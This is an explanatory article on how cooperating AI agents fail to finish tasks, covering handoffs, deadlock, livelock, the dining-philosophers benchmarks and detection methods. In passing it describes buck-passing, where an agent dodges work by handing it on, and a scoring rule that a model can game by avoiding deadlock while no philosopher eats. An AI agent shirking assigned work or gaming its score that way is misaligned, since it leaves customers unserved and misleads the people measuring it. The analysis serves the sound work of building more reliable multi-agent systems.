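# Delegation loops and buck-passing among cooperating AI agents

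## How AI agents hand work to each other

Delegation loops and buck-passing are two ways a task can go unfinished when several AI agents share it. In a delegation loop, agents pass the task on until it returns to one that has already held it. In buck-passing, an agent that could have done the task passes it on to avoid the work. Both have long occurred in human offices, and computer scientists have studied close relatives of the loop in computer networks. The newer cases involve programs built on language models, which choose where to send a task by reading a description of it in ordinary prose.

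### Agents and their principals

An agent is a large language model run in a loop with tools, which are ordinary software functions that do things like search a database or issue a payment. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides the loop into planning how to make progress, acting through tools and observing the outcome. A surrounding program, the harness, turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back. In OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, the loop runs until it meets an exit condition, such as an error, a maximum number of turns, or a reply that contains no tool call. The software therefore treats an agent that replies without calling a tool as finished, whether or not anyone has done the work.

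An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. For a shop's customer-service agent, that is the shop, even though the agent spends its time talking to customers. Agents that work together may have different principals, which seems to make cooperation harder. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) built four simulated environments in which users had to share resources such as a budget. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody, and some teams stalled as they grew. Work can also get stuck when all the agents serve the same company.

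### Why divide the work at all

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* gives three reasons for using more than one agent. One is to protect context, the text a model has in front of it when it produces its next output. Context is limited, and a model's answers can get worse as irrelevant material piles up. If an agent diagnosing a technical fault looks up the customer's order, the lookup may add more than 2,000 tokens (word fragments) of order history to its context. A separate agent can do the lookup and send back only the 50 to 100 tokens that matter. Another reason is that several agents can search in different places at once.

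The remaining reason is specialisation. An agent with forty tools for three business platforms often picks the wrong tool, and three agents with a short list each do better. But something then has to route each request to a specialist, and the right choice isn't obvious when a request fits two specialists or neither.

In Anthropic's tests, multi-agent systems typically used three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Orchestration and handoffs* recommends starting with one agent and adding specialists only where they bring a material improvement.

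Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026 and found that few organisations connect agents to one another by design. The exceptions were mainly coding tools, which start worker agents for parallel subtasks, and some customer-facing systems in which a router sends each query to a specialist agent.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents at Anthropic, one lead and 999 helpers, that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Dozens of agents and a researcher had needed 11 days for the first such proof, published in September 2026. The larger team had a head start, because Anthropic gave it a list of intermediate statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the earlier effort. The task also suited a large team because it splits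 into many pieces and a computer can check each one. Even so, early attempts at the September proof failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. They recovered once they had a shared graph of the statements that showed which ones were ready to work on.

### Call-and-return, and handoff

There are two basic ways to give another agent a task. In call-and-return, the delegating agent keeps the task and waits for a result. In OpenAI's example, a user asks a manager agent to translate "hello" into Spanish, French and Italian. The manager calls three translation agents, collects their answers and replies to the user, who never deals with the translators. Some systems let the delegating agent do other work while it waits, but the result still comes back to it.

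In a handoff, one agent passes a task to another and stops working on it. In OpenAI's example, a customer asks when a recent purchase will arrive. A triage agent reads the question and hands it to an order-management agent, which takes over the conversation and answers the customer.

Calling another agent as a tool and handing work off to it look almost the same to the model making the choice. In OpenAI's software, a handoff is itself a kind of tool call, but the harness handles it differently. After an ordinary call, the harness runs the other agent and returns its output to the caller. After a handoff, it starts the new agent with the conversation so far, and the new agent takes over from the old one.

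According to Microsoft's Agent Framework documentation, the receiver of a handoff takes full ownership of the task, whereas an agent that uses others as tools, as in call-and-return, retains overall responsibility for it. If a call fails, the task goes back to an agent that is still responsible for it. After a handoff, the sender has no further responsibility and may never learn the outcome. The task comes back only if the developer has set up a handoff in the return direction, which OpenAI mentions as an option. This is sensible, but it also allows agents to pass a task around in a loop.

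Systems also differ in which agents may give work to which. An orchestrator is an agent or program that divides a task and assigns the parts to other agents, usually called sub-agents. Peers are agents of equal standing, and any of them may pass work to another. Orchestrators mostly use call-and-return and peers mostly use handoffs, but not always. A triage agent at the head of a system hands off its tasks permanently, and a peer can ask another peer a question and wait for the reply.

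In some systems, agents don't send tasks to each other. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes teams whose members claim tasks from a shared queue, and systems with no coordinator, in which agents read from and write to a common store. The thousand-agent team had a lead with instructions to split up the problem and assign the parts, but its agents also claimed tasks in a shared database.

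Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that current agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle to work with long-lived equals. Anthropic's researchers had groups of up to 80 agents spend twelve hours building a browser game. In the 80-agent groups, two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, proposed 876 and 980 code changes respectively, but merged few of them into the common version. The newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but largely by keeping to their own files. Sonnet 5 was the only model that both shared code and got it merged.

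The researchers also named one agent chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it, which made little difference. This may mean that a hierarchy written into a prompt has little effect. But the games were bad under every arrangement, so a modest benefit would have been hard to see.

### What travels with the task

Delegation means giving another agent a task together with some authority and responsibility for it, not just splitting a job into parts. This definition is enough for most purposes. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, sets a higher standard, defining intelligent delegation as "a sequence of decisions involving task allocation" that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. The definition also requires clear roles and boundaries, clear intent, and some means of establishing trust between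 the parties. Tomašev and colleagues argue that existing systems, which rely on simple heuristics, fall short of this standard.

At least four things can move between agents, though not necessarily together. The task is a statement of what somebody wants done. Context is everything that helps in doing it, such as the conversation so far and the customer's records. Authority is permission to act, such as access to the tool that issues refunds. Responsibility is the duty to see the task through. (Accountability, the duty of an identified party to explain an outcome and bear its consequences, is harder to place on a program.)

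Context is the easiest thing to lose when one agent hands work to another. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot sends a booking agent a plain-text request that is accurate but omits the departure airport and class of travel. The booking agent assumes, as it usually does, that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and books a business-class seat from the wrong city. If the chatbot had filled in a form with a field for each detail, the empty fields would have prompted the booking agent to stop and ask. Anthropic compares repeated losses of this kind to a game of telephone.

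Better engineering can fix much of this. The customer-facing routers that Reid and colleagues encountered pass on the full original context, which makes misunderstanding unlikely.

Authority is more awkward to hand over, because a complete message can still leave unclear what its receiver may do. Tomašev and colleagues recommend that an agent delegating part of its task pass on only the permissions that part requires. If those permissions are too narrow, the receiver cannot finish the task. Receiving agents also tend to assume that a request from another agent is authorised, even though it may lack any principal's approval, and Reid and colleagues list this as a risk factor.

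Responsibility is the hardest of the four to determine. A handoff always transfers control, but whether it also transfers a duty depends on how the instructions describe each agent's job. Tomašev and colleagues worry that in long chains, where A delegates to B and B to C, each agent may become an "unthinking router" that forwards whatever does not break a hard rule. They also foresee marginally qualified agents passing tasks back and forth. Both warnings draw on theory and on human organisations, and the paper reports no measurements of either problem.

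### The refund that nobody issues

For example, a customer might ask for a refund from a shop with separate agents for support, billing and policy. The support agent hands the request to the billing agent because it involves money. The billing agent classifies it as a policy question, since somebody must first establish whether the customer qualifies, and hands it to the policy agent. The policy agent classifies it as a billing question, since it concerns a charge on an account, and hands it back. Both classifications are plausible because a refund request involves both billing and policy. This can happen even when each agent has the whole conversation.

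OpenAI notes that one can model a system of agents as a graph, with the agents as nodes and the tool calls or handoffs between them as edges. Handoffs have a direction, so the edges are arrows. In the shop's graph, arrows run from support to billing, from billing to policy, and from policy back to billing.

Support → Billing ⇄ Policy

The billing and policy agents can hand a request back and forth, but neither can pass it to anyone else, such as a human employee or the support agent. The sample code in OpenAI's documentation has similar triage, billing and refund agents, but only the triage agent can hand off requests, so a request can never return to an agent that has already held it.

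The graph shows where a request may go, but the agents determine the route it takes. In Microsoft's software, the developer declares the agents and the arrows between them, and the agents choose among the arrows as they run (Microsoft, 2026). In the shop, the request goes from support to billing to policy, then back to billing, then to policy again, and so on. The return arrow makes this loop possible, but it would do no harm if the billing agent issued or refused the refund the second time the request arrived, because the customer would then have an answer. Under call-and-return, the support agent would still be holding the request and could at least tell the customer that something had gone wrong.

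When a customer gets no answer, any of four failures could be the cause, and the customer can't see which. In a deadlock, each agent in a group waits for another, so none can proceed. For example, billing waits for a ruling from policy while policy waits for an account record from billing. In a livelock, the agents keep acting, as they do on the route above, but the request never gets closer to a decision. In buck-passing, an agent that could have handled the request transfers it, or the blame for it, to avoid handling it. In diffusion of responsibility, the members of a group fail to act where each would have acted alone. For example, all three agents can see the complaint in a shared queue, and each leaves it there.

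## Deadlock: agents that wait for each other

Suppose the shop with the support, billing and policy agents switches from handoffs to call-and-return. The support agent asks billing for the refund and waits. Billing asks policy whether the customer qualifies and waits. Policy needs to know when the payment cleared, so it asks billing for the account record and waits. Billing takes one request at a time, so it won't look at policy's question until it has finished the refund, which it can't do without policy's ruling. All three agents wait until something outside the group intervenes.

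Designers of operating systems ran into deadlock when computers began to run several programs at once, and much of what they worked out applies to language-model agents with little change.

### The four conditions

Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani (1971), in *System Deadlocks*, gave four conditions that must all hold for a deadlock to occur:

- Mutual exclusion: each task needs sole use of some resource.
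- Hold and wait: a task keeps the resources it has while it waits for more.
- No preemption: nothing can take a resource away from a task before the task has finished with it.
- Circular wait: the tasks form a ring in which each holds something that the next one is requesting.

Coffman and colleagues illustrate deadlock with a traffic jam around a square, with a car stuck at each corner. Two cars can't share a space, no car leaves its space until the one ahead is free, nobody tows cars away, and each car is waiting for a space held by the next, all the way around the square. The spaces are the resources in this example, but they also counted programs and data as resources. For agents that call one another, the resource is often another agent's next free turn.

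Mutual exclusion holds in the shop because there is one billing agent and it handles one request at a time. It would also hold if two agents had to edit the same file. But whether it holds depends on how the developer set up the software, since many systems can start a second copy of an agent.

Call-and-return involves hold and wait, but handoffs don't, because the sender of a handoff isn't waiting for anything. Agents that only hand off can therefore pass a request around forever (a livelock), but they can't deadlock over it.

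No preemption is the deadlock condition that fits agents least well, because the harness can cancel a call or put a time limit on it. Coffman and colleagues observed that taking a processor away from a task is easy, because the system can save the task's state and restore it later, while taking away a tape drive may destroy work. An agent's conversation is also easy to save, but interrupting its actions in the world can do damage, as with the tape drive. If the harness stops an agent after it has debited one account and before it has credited another, restoring the conversation won't reverse the debit.

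Circular wait depends on which agents may call which and on what they decide to do. A programmer can read an ordinary program and list the calls it might make. An agent chooses its calls as it runs, so the shop's agents might process hundreds of refunds and then deadlock on one with a missing payment date.

Removing any one condition prevents deadlock, and Coffman and colleagues describe three ways to do it. First, a task can request everything it needs at the start. In the shop, billing would send the account record along with its question, so policy would have no reason to call back. The message would be longer, and policy might not need all of it. Second, a task that can't get a further resource must release the ones it holds and ask for them all again later. Third, tasks can be allowed to request resources only in a fixed order. If support may call billing and billing may call policy,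 but never the reverse, no ring can form. Policy then can't ask billing for a missing record, so this rule works best if billing sends complete requests.

### When a circle of waits is a deadlock

A wait-for graph shows who is waiting for whom at a given moment. In the version that Knapp (1987), in *Deadlock Detection in Distributed Databases*, uses to compare detection methods, each process is a node, and an arrow runs from a waiting process to every process it is waiting for. The shop's graph looks like this:

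Support → Billing ⇄ Policy

This graph has the same shape as the shop's handoff graph, but its arrows show agents' unanswered calls rather than where a request was allowed to go.

The loop between billing and policy is a cycle. If agents need every reply they have asked for, a cycle always means deadlock, because each agent in it is waiting for the next and none can go first. OpenAI's translation manager is an example of an agent that needs every reply, since it needs all three translations.

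A cycle may be harmless if a waiting agent needs only one of several replies. Suppose billing had asked both the policy agent and a human manager, and would act on whichever ruling came first. Billing and policy would still be waiting for each other in a cycle, but the manager wouldn't be waiting for anyone. Once the manager answered, billing could finish the refund and then answer policy's question. If billing had needed both rulings, the manager's answer would not have ended the deadlock.

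When any one reply is enough for an agent to continue, the sign of deadlock is a knot, a group of nodes whose arrows lead only to one another. Precisely, a node is in a knot if every node it can reach can also reach it. Billing is not in a knot, because an arrow leads from it to the manager and none leads back. Without the manager, billing and policy would form a knot. When each agent is waiting for exactly one reply, as in the original refund, the two tests give the same result.

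Spare copies of an agent have a similar effect. Coffman and colleagues showed that when a system has several interchangeable resources of one type, a cycle is necessary for deadlock but no longer sufficient. If two billing agents share a queue, the idle one could answer the policy agent while the other waits.

Neither test covers an agent that is still working. *Distributed Deadlock Detection* (Chandy, Misra and Haas, 1983) defines a group as deadlocked only if all its members are idle, each is waiting only for other members, and no messages are in transit between them. If billing were running a computation that would never end, policy would wait forever without being deadlocked under this definition. The definition excludes this case because no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will finish. A language-model agent that is still producing text may answer in a minute or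 go on until its budget runs out, and the graph looks the same in both cases.

### Finding the cycle

Finding a cycle is easy if a single program starts all the agents and sees all their calls. *SyncPlan* (You, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this for teams of game-playing agents. A language model writes a plan for the whole team, which can include explicit instructions to wait until a teammate reaches a milestone or something in the game reaches a certain state. At every frame of the game, ordinary code draws the wait-for graph and looks for a cycle. If it finds one, the language model makes a new plan. *SyncPlan* sensibly records deadlocks separately from runs that hit a time limit, because a slow team may not be stuck.

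SyncPlan's graph includes only waits for teammates. Suppose one agent is waiting for a door to open, and the teammate who should open it is waiting for that agent. The graph would have one arrow and no cycle, and the run would probably end in a timeout.

Waits are even harder to detect when agents express them in ordinary prose. An agent might end its turn by saying it will continue once the policy agent confirms. Many harnesses treat a reply without a tool call as the end of the agent's work, so they would not record a wait. Two agents could both stop this way, each expecting to hear from the other, and the harness would report that both had finished.

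When agents run on different machines, perhaps at different companies, there may be no single machine that has the whole graph. Chandy and colleagues solve this by sending a short message, called a probe, along the arrows. If the probe returns to the process that started the search, that process is on a cycle.

A probe labelled (i, j, k) travels from j to k as part of a search on behalf of i. The machine that runs k discards the probe unless k is waiting, k still owes j a reply, and the machine has not already recorded that i depends on k. If all three conditions hold, the machine records that dependency and sends a new probe to whatever k is waiting for. Without the check for an existing record, probes could circulate forever.

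Suppose the shop's three agents run on separate servers, and call them S, B and P for support, billing and policy. Each server knows which call its own agent is waiting on and which requests have come in. A search on behalf of billing goes as follows:

1. Billing has been waiting for a while, so its server sends the probe (B, B, P) to policy's server.
2. Policy is waiting and hasn't answered billing. Its server records that billing depends on policy. Policy is waiting for billing, so the server sends (B, P, B).
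3. Billing's server receives a probe from a search that began with billing. Billing is therefore waiting, through policy, for itself, and the server declares a deadlock.

A search on behalf of support does not detect the deadlock. Support's server sends (S, S, B), billing's server accepts it and sends (S, B, P), and policy's server accepts that and sends (S, P, B). Billing's server has already recorded that support depends on billing, so it discards the probe. Support is deadlocked too, but no probe comes back to it because it is waiting for an agent in the cycle and is not in the cycle itself. Knapp notes that a process in this position may never learn from its own search that it is deadlocked. Chandy and colleagues suggest that a process that finds it is deadlocked should tell the processes waiting for it. This would be worth doing in the shop, since only support can explain the delay to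 the customer.

The probes add little traffic. A search sends at most one short probe in each direction between any two agents that communicate, so ten agents that all communicate with one another would need no more than 90. Chandy and colleagues also recommend starting a search only after a process has been idle for a set time, because most waits end by themselves.

If a process can continue after hearing from any one of several others, the search uses queries and replies instead. A waiting process sends a query to everyone it might hear from, and they pass it on in the same way. A process that is still waiting answers the first query it gets in a search only after it has received replies to all the queries it passed on. It answers any later query from the same search immediately. If the process that began the search gets a reply to every query it sent, it is deadlocked. In the example with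 the human manager, the manager is at work and doesn't reply, so billing never gets all its replies and never declares a deadlock.

False alarms are possible if agents can give up waiting. Policy's call might time out while a probe is on its way, and the probe would then report a cycle that no longer exists. Knapp calls these phantom deadlocks and points out that no detection method can rule them out when processes can abort unexpectedly. For agents, the usual result would be an unnecessary restart.

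Once a deadlock is detected, something still has to break the circle. Coffman and colleagues suggest aborting the deadlocked tasks, either all at once or one at a time until the rest can proceed. They also describe a method that assigns a penalty to taking away each resource and finds the set with the lowest total. In the shop, cancelling policy's call would probably carry the lowest penalty. Policy could then tell billing that it can't rule without a payment date, and billing could supply one.

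### One circular call, several outcomes

The refund deadlocks only because policy's question goes to the same billing agent that is already waiting. In many systems, a call to billing would start a new copy of the agent with an empty context. The copy isn't waiting for anything, so it can look up the account record and answer. Policy then gives its ruling, and the original billing agent issues the refund despite the circular call.

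But the copy has the same instructions as the original. If policy's question mentions a refund, the copy may decide that it needs a ruling and call policy, which starts a fresh copy of policy, which calls billing again. This is endless recursion. The wait-for graph is now a chain that keeps growing:

Billing 1 → Policy 1 → Billing 2 → Policy 2 → ...

The chain never forms a cycle, and its newest agent is always busy, so neither a cycle check nor a probe would detect the problem. Recursion also costs more than deadlock, because deadlocked agents use no tokens while they wait, whereas each new copy uses more until the money runs out or a recursion limit stops the chain.

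A system can also prevent deadlock by interrupting an agent's wait. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents* (O'Connor, 2026) describes SPELL, an experimental programming language in which a model writes the code that controls its own next turn. If a SPELL agent is sleeping until it gets a reply and another agent asks it a question, the system wakes it and cancels the wait. Agents therefore can't get stuck waiting for each other in a cycle, though an interrupted agent may have to return to its own question later.

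Circular delegation can also crash the software instead of deadlocking it. CrewAI is an open-source framework for building teams of agents, in which a delegation is a tool call that stays open until the other agent answers. Malla and Siby (2026), in *From Monoliths to Swarms*, found that circular delegation in CrewAI left the original call unresolved and ended the run with an error. They created the loop deliberately, so their experiments don't show how often it happens in ordinary use. For the customer, a crash is arguably better than a deadlock, because somebody is more likely to notice it.

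### Language models as dining philosophers

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested whether language models can avoid deadlock themselves, using a classic puzzle from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left, nobody can eat.

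In DPBench, separate instances of the same model play the philosophers. At each step, a philosopher learns who holds the two nearest forks and chooses to grab the left one, grab the right one, release what it holds, or wait. In the main version, all five act at once, and if two reach for the same fork, the lower-numbered philosopher gets it. A philosopher with both forks at the end of a step eats and puts them down. An episode lasts up to 30 steps. The prompt includes the goal and a warning about deadlock, but no strategy.

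Hasan and BusiReddyGari ran 20 or 30 episodes for each model, and the same test with players that chose at random:

| Player | Episodes | Deadlock rate | 95% confidence interval | Meals per step, whole table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25.0% | 11.2–46.9% | 0.446 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55.0% | 34.2–74.2% | 0.455 |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70.0% | 48.1–85.5% | 0.437 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% | 59.1–88.2% | 0.271 |
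| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90.0% | 74.4–96.5% | 0.146 |
| Random play | 30 | 13.3% | 5.3–29.7% | 0.303 |

All five models deadlocked more often than random play, although for GPT-5.2 the difference could be chance. Randomness is a good way to avoid this kind of deadlock, because it makes five identical players in identical positions less likely to all make the same choice. Hasan and BusiReddyGari treat random play as the behaviour of a player that doesn't understand the task, so their comparison makes the models' performance look worse than it was. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 also served more meals than random play, despite deadlocking more.

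Hasan and BusiReddyGari then varied the conditions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that did worst. One round of messages before each move made little difference, and 86.7% of episodes still ended in deadlock. Three rounds produced no deadlocks in 20 episodes, and five rounds produced one. Showing the model what had happened over the last few steps had no detectable effect.

An ordering rule in the prompt also brought deadlocks down to zero in 20 episodes. It told even-numbered philosophers to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left. Philosophers 0 and 1 then both start with the fork between them, so one of them goes without and the ring can't close. This rule produced the most meals of any condition with five philosophers, 0.733 per step, but shared them unevenly. A prompt that suggested sometimes waiting before grabbing a fork also eliminated deadlocks, with far fewer meals.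 Simply asking the model to think about what its neighbours would do, with no fixed rule, left one deadlock in 20. (With so few episodes, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%.)

From this, Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that success is "determined by the protocol, not by the model's capability". The experiments only partly support this. Changing the protocol made a huge difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only model on which they tried the prompts and the extra message rounds. But the model evidently matters too, since under the same protocol GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of episodes and Gemini in 90%.

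Group size affects the deadlock rate partly through simple probability. With ten philosophers instead of five, Gemini's deadlock rate fell from 90% to 10% and Llama's from 76.7% to 16.7%, but the rate for random play also fell, from 13.3% to zero. Deadlock requires every philosopher to hold exactly one fork, which is possible only if they all hold the fork on the same side. If each chose a side by tossing a coin, all would choose the same one 1 time in 16 at a table of five, and 1 time in 512 at a table of ten. A larger table therefore makes deadlock rarer even if the agents coordinate no better, so these results don't show that larger teams of agents are safer in general.

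DPBench's definition of deadlock is also a problem. It counts an episode as deadlocked as soon as every fork is taken and nobody has two, even though a philosopher could end the standoff by releasing a fork. Coffman and colleagues' tasks cannot end a deadlock this way. The 90% figure for Gemini therefore measures how often the players reached a standoff, including some they might have resolved.

Episodes that run out of time can also count as deadlocks. When philosophers took turns, most models never deadlocked, but Claude Opus 4.5 did in 60% of episodes, largely because its philosophers kept choosing to wait until time ran out. DPBench's stated rule is that an episode counts as a deadlock if time runs out before every philosopher has eaten a target number of meals. That rule is hard to reconcile with the results for random players taking turns. The whole table averaged about 1.4 meals per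 episode, so at least one philosopher usually ate nothing, but none of these episodes counted as deadlocks. The rule in an appendix, that there must be no progress during the whole episode, fits the figures better.

Later in 2026, *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari) tested newer models. With five philosophers and 30 episodes per model, the deadlock rate was 10% for Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2, 30% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 53% for GPT-5.4. The test had changed, so the lower rates for every company but OpenAI may not reflect progress. Philosophers took turns in a shuffled order, an episode lasted only five rounds, and running out of time no longer counted as deadlock. The study also didn't include random play for comparison. No results seem to be available for models released since then.

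The new test scored each episode, with one point for avoiding deadlock, up to half a point for meals, and small penalties for idleness and unequal shares. Hasan and BusiReddyGari trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, on this score, but it did no better afterwards, deadlocking in 90% of episodes compared with 87% before. They made only one training run, so the result is weak evidence about training in general. They also point out that the score is flawed because a model can do well even if no philosopher eats. Mistral-Small 24B's philosophers never ate, but it averaged 0.827, close to the 0.866 of Claude Opus 4.7, because it avoided deadlock in 25 of its 30 episodes.

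## Livelock and circular handoffs: activity without progress

If the shop goes back to handoffs, its refund request can no longer cause a deadlock, but the billing and policy agents can still pass it back and forth for as long as the shop pays for tokens. A wait-for graph would have no arrows, and anyone watching would see two busy agents. This is a livelock, in which the agents keep acting but the request never gets closer to an answer.

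### Safety and liveness

The difficult word in that definition is "never". Computer scientists handle it by separating two kinds of requirement. A safety property is a requirement that nothing bad happens, and a liveness property is a requirement that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made this exact. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, in which a run that ends simply repeats its last state, and a property as the set of runs that have it. Then:

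- P is a safety property if every run that violates P does so at some definite point, after which no continuation can put things right.
- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning of a run has at least one continuation that satisfies P.

"The shop pays only customers who qualify" is a safety property. If billing pays the wrong person, an engineer can point to the step where it happened. "Every refund request eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property. No number of handoffs proves that it has been violated, because the next agent might still answer.

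Alpern and Schneider class freedom from deadlock as a safety property, and termination and guaranteed service as liveness properties. This is why livelock is harder to detect. A deadlock exists at a particular moment, so a program with the whole wait-for graph can find it. But a log of a thousand handoffs could be the start of a livelock, or of a run in which the next agent issues the refund. To tell which, an engineer needs to know something about the agents, such as whether any of them is allowed to issue it. (A hop limit, a fixed maximum number of handoffs, avoids the problem by replacing "eventually" with a deadline, which makes the requirement a safety property.)

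Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The shop needs both kinds, because agents could stay safe by never paying anyone, or always give an answer by instantly approving every request.

Several other conditions look like livelock to a customer who is waiting:

| Condition | Are agents working on the task? | Is it getting closer to completion? | Example in the shop |
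|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | No, they are waiting for each other | No | Billing and policy each need the other's reply |
| Livelock | Yes | No | Billing and policy keep handing the request back |
| Starvation | No, they are serving other tasks | No | Billing always takes a newer request first |
| Slow work | Yes | Yes | Policy reads two years of order history |
| Useful revision | Yes | Yes, although it returns to earlier holders | Billing corrects a payment after policy finds an error |

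Progress is hard to measure, so studies often measure something easier to observe. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) classifies an episode as a livelock when its tool calls are repetitive enough. But an agent that checks every hour whether a payment has cleared also repeats its calls, and it may be doing its job. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has a category for agents that keep running without a valid termination condition. This comes closer to describing a lack of progress, but some agents, such as one that watches for fraud, are supposed to run indefinitely.

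Agents can also fail to make progress without repeating themselves exactly. *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (2026) describes "polite loops" in sales negotiations, in which an agent writes a fluent, relevant message, the other side rejects it, and the agent tries the same approach in new words. A program that looks for identical messages would miss such a loop.

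### Cycles without livelock, and livelock without cycles

A handoff cycle returns a task to an agent that has already held it, but a cycle alone isn't livelock. Suppose billing hands the refund to policy, policy rules that the customer qualifies and hands it back, and billing pays. This cycle made progress because the request came back with a ruling that billing needed.

Livelock doesn't require a handoff cycle either, since a single agent can get stuck. The AI Village is a project in which agents with their own computers and a group chat pursue a shared goal over several weeks. According to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025), Google's Gemini once sent more than 40 messages in a row announcing that it would stop using its computer, until an organiser stepped in. (Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote this account, and AI Digest warns that it may contain errors.)

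Agents in a livelock may never return to an earlier state. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) gives the example of robots that keep making new manoeuvres to avoid each other. The endless recursion between billing and policy is similar, because each call starts a new copy of the other agent.

Plans can grow in the same way. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes AI Village agents brainstorming uses for a tool that let them ask humans to do things in the physical world. One agent proposed a scavenger hunt. Within five minutes the plan included buried time capsules, environmental sensors, civic surveys and activities across 24 time zones, and it collapsed because it had grown too large. Each addition made sense given the ones before it, and there was no loop to detect.

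A cycle is unavoidable in one common case, when a fixed team of n agents keeps handing a request on and nobody finishes it. After n handoffs, the request has been held n + 1 times, so at least one agent must have held it more than once. In the shop, this happens by the third handoff. A repeat holder is therefore a useful early warning in a fixed team, even though the request may be about to succeed.

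### How many agents will hold the request

Suppose each agent that holds the refund request finishes it with probability q, regardless of what has happened before. Let N be the number of holders, counting from billing and including the one that finishes. If the same agent holds the request twice, it counts twice. There are more than k holders only if the first k all pass the request on, so

P(N > k) = (1 − q)^k

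Adding these probabilities for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on gives the expected number of holders:

E[N] = 1 + (1 − q) + (1 − q)² + ... = 1/q

If q is 1/4, a request goes through four holders on average, and about 6% of requests are still unfinished after ten holders. If q is 1/20, the average is twenty holders, and about 60% of requests are still unfinished after ten.

As long as q is above zero, the chance that a request is still circulating shrinks towards zero. An endless run has probability zero, though it is conceivable, just as a coin could land tails forever.

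If q is zero, the request circulates forever. Instructions alone can cause this. Suppose the billing agent is told to leave every question of eligibility to the policy agent, and the policy agent is told to leave every disputed charge to billing. Each rule is reasonable, but a request for a refund of a disputed charge falls under both, so each agent correctly passes it to the other. A more capable model with the same instructions would do the same, unless it noticed the problem and could tell a human.

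One agent with a chance of finishing is enough to prevent this. If billing finishes the request one time in five and policy never does, billing holds it five times on average and policy four times in between, for an average of nine turns.

An average can hide the cases where q is zero. Suppose billing immediately finishes 98 of every 100 requests, and no agent can finish the other two. A developer who put the measured 98% success rate into the formula would expect about 1.02 holders per request, but the true average is infinite because the other two requests never end.

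The chance of finishing may also change as a request travels. It could rise if agents notice that the request has come back, or fall if they treat earlier handoffs as precedents. If it falls fast enough, a request can circulate forever even though every holder has some chance of finishing it. For example, if successive holders finish with probability 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance that nobody ever does is

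3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × ... = 1/2

### Why the same thing happens again

The state of a run is everything that affects what happens next: which agent holds the request, the text in its context, its stored memory, and the data its tools would return. Routing is deterministic if the current state determines the next one. In that case, if the state at step 7 is the same as at step 3, step 8 must be the same as step 4, step 9 the same as step 5, and so on. The run repeats the same four steps forever unless something outside it changes.

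Language models usually choose their output partly at random, so an agent that returns to the same state may choose differently. This can break the loop if at least one state in it gives some chance of finishing. Randomness doesn't help if no agent has permission to issue the refund.

Agents may also behave less randomly than one would expect. Anthropic reports that agents with the same model and similar context tend to act alike, even when they have a huge range of options. In an early version of its game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently created a code branch called "mvp-game-loop". A billing agent that has classified a request as a policy question will probably classify it the same way next time if its context hasn't changed.

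Whether anything has changed when the request returns depends on what the harness passes on with it. If the harness passes on the whole conversation, the text grows with every handoff, so the exact state cannot recur. On the second visit, billing can read its own earlier handoff and policy's reason for returning the request. If the harness passes on only the customer's original message and the agents keep no memory, the system has just two states, depending on whether billing or policy has the message. Deterministic agents would then repeat themselves as soon as the request came back. Agents that choose partly at random would have the same chance of finishing on every visit, which is the assumption behind 1/q.

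*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents with email, chat and their own computers, describes something similar with a single agent. The researchers told the agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it kept replying to emails it had already answered. They first asked it to devise a way of tracking its replies, and eventually restricted it to unread emails. The second fix is neat because the mailbox itself records which emails the agent has dealt with.

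Summaries can lose history too. AI Village agents condense their memory files when they get too long, and Kozobarich observes that this keeps the conclusions but may lose the reasoning and uncertainty behind them. In the shop, a summary might say that the refund is a policy question but omit that the policy agent has already sent it back.

An agent that has the history may not use it. Having the history made no detectable difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash in Hasan and BusiReddyGari's dining philosophers game.

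### A flooded job queue

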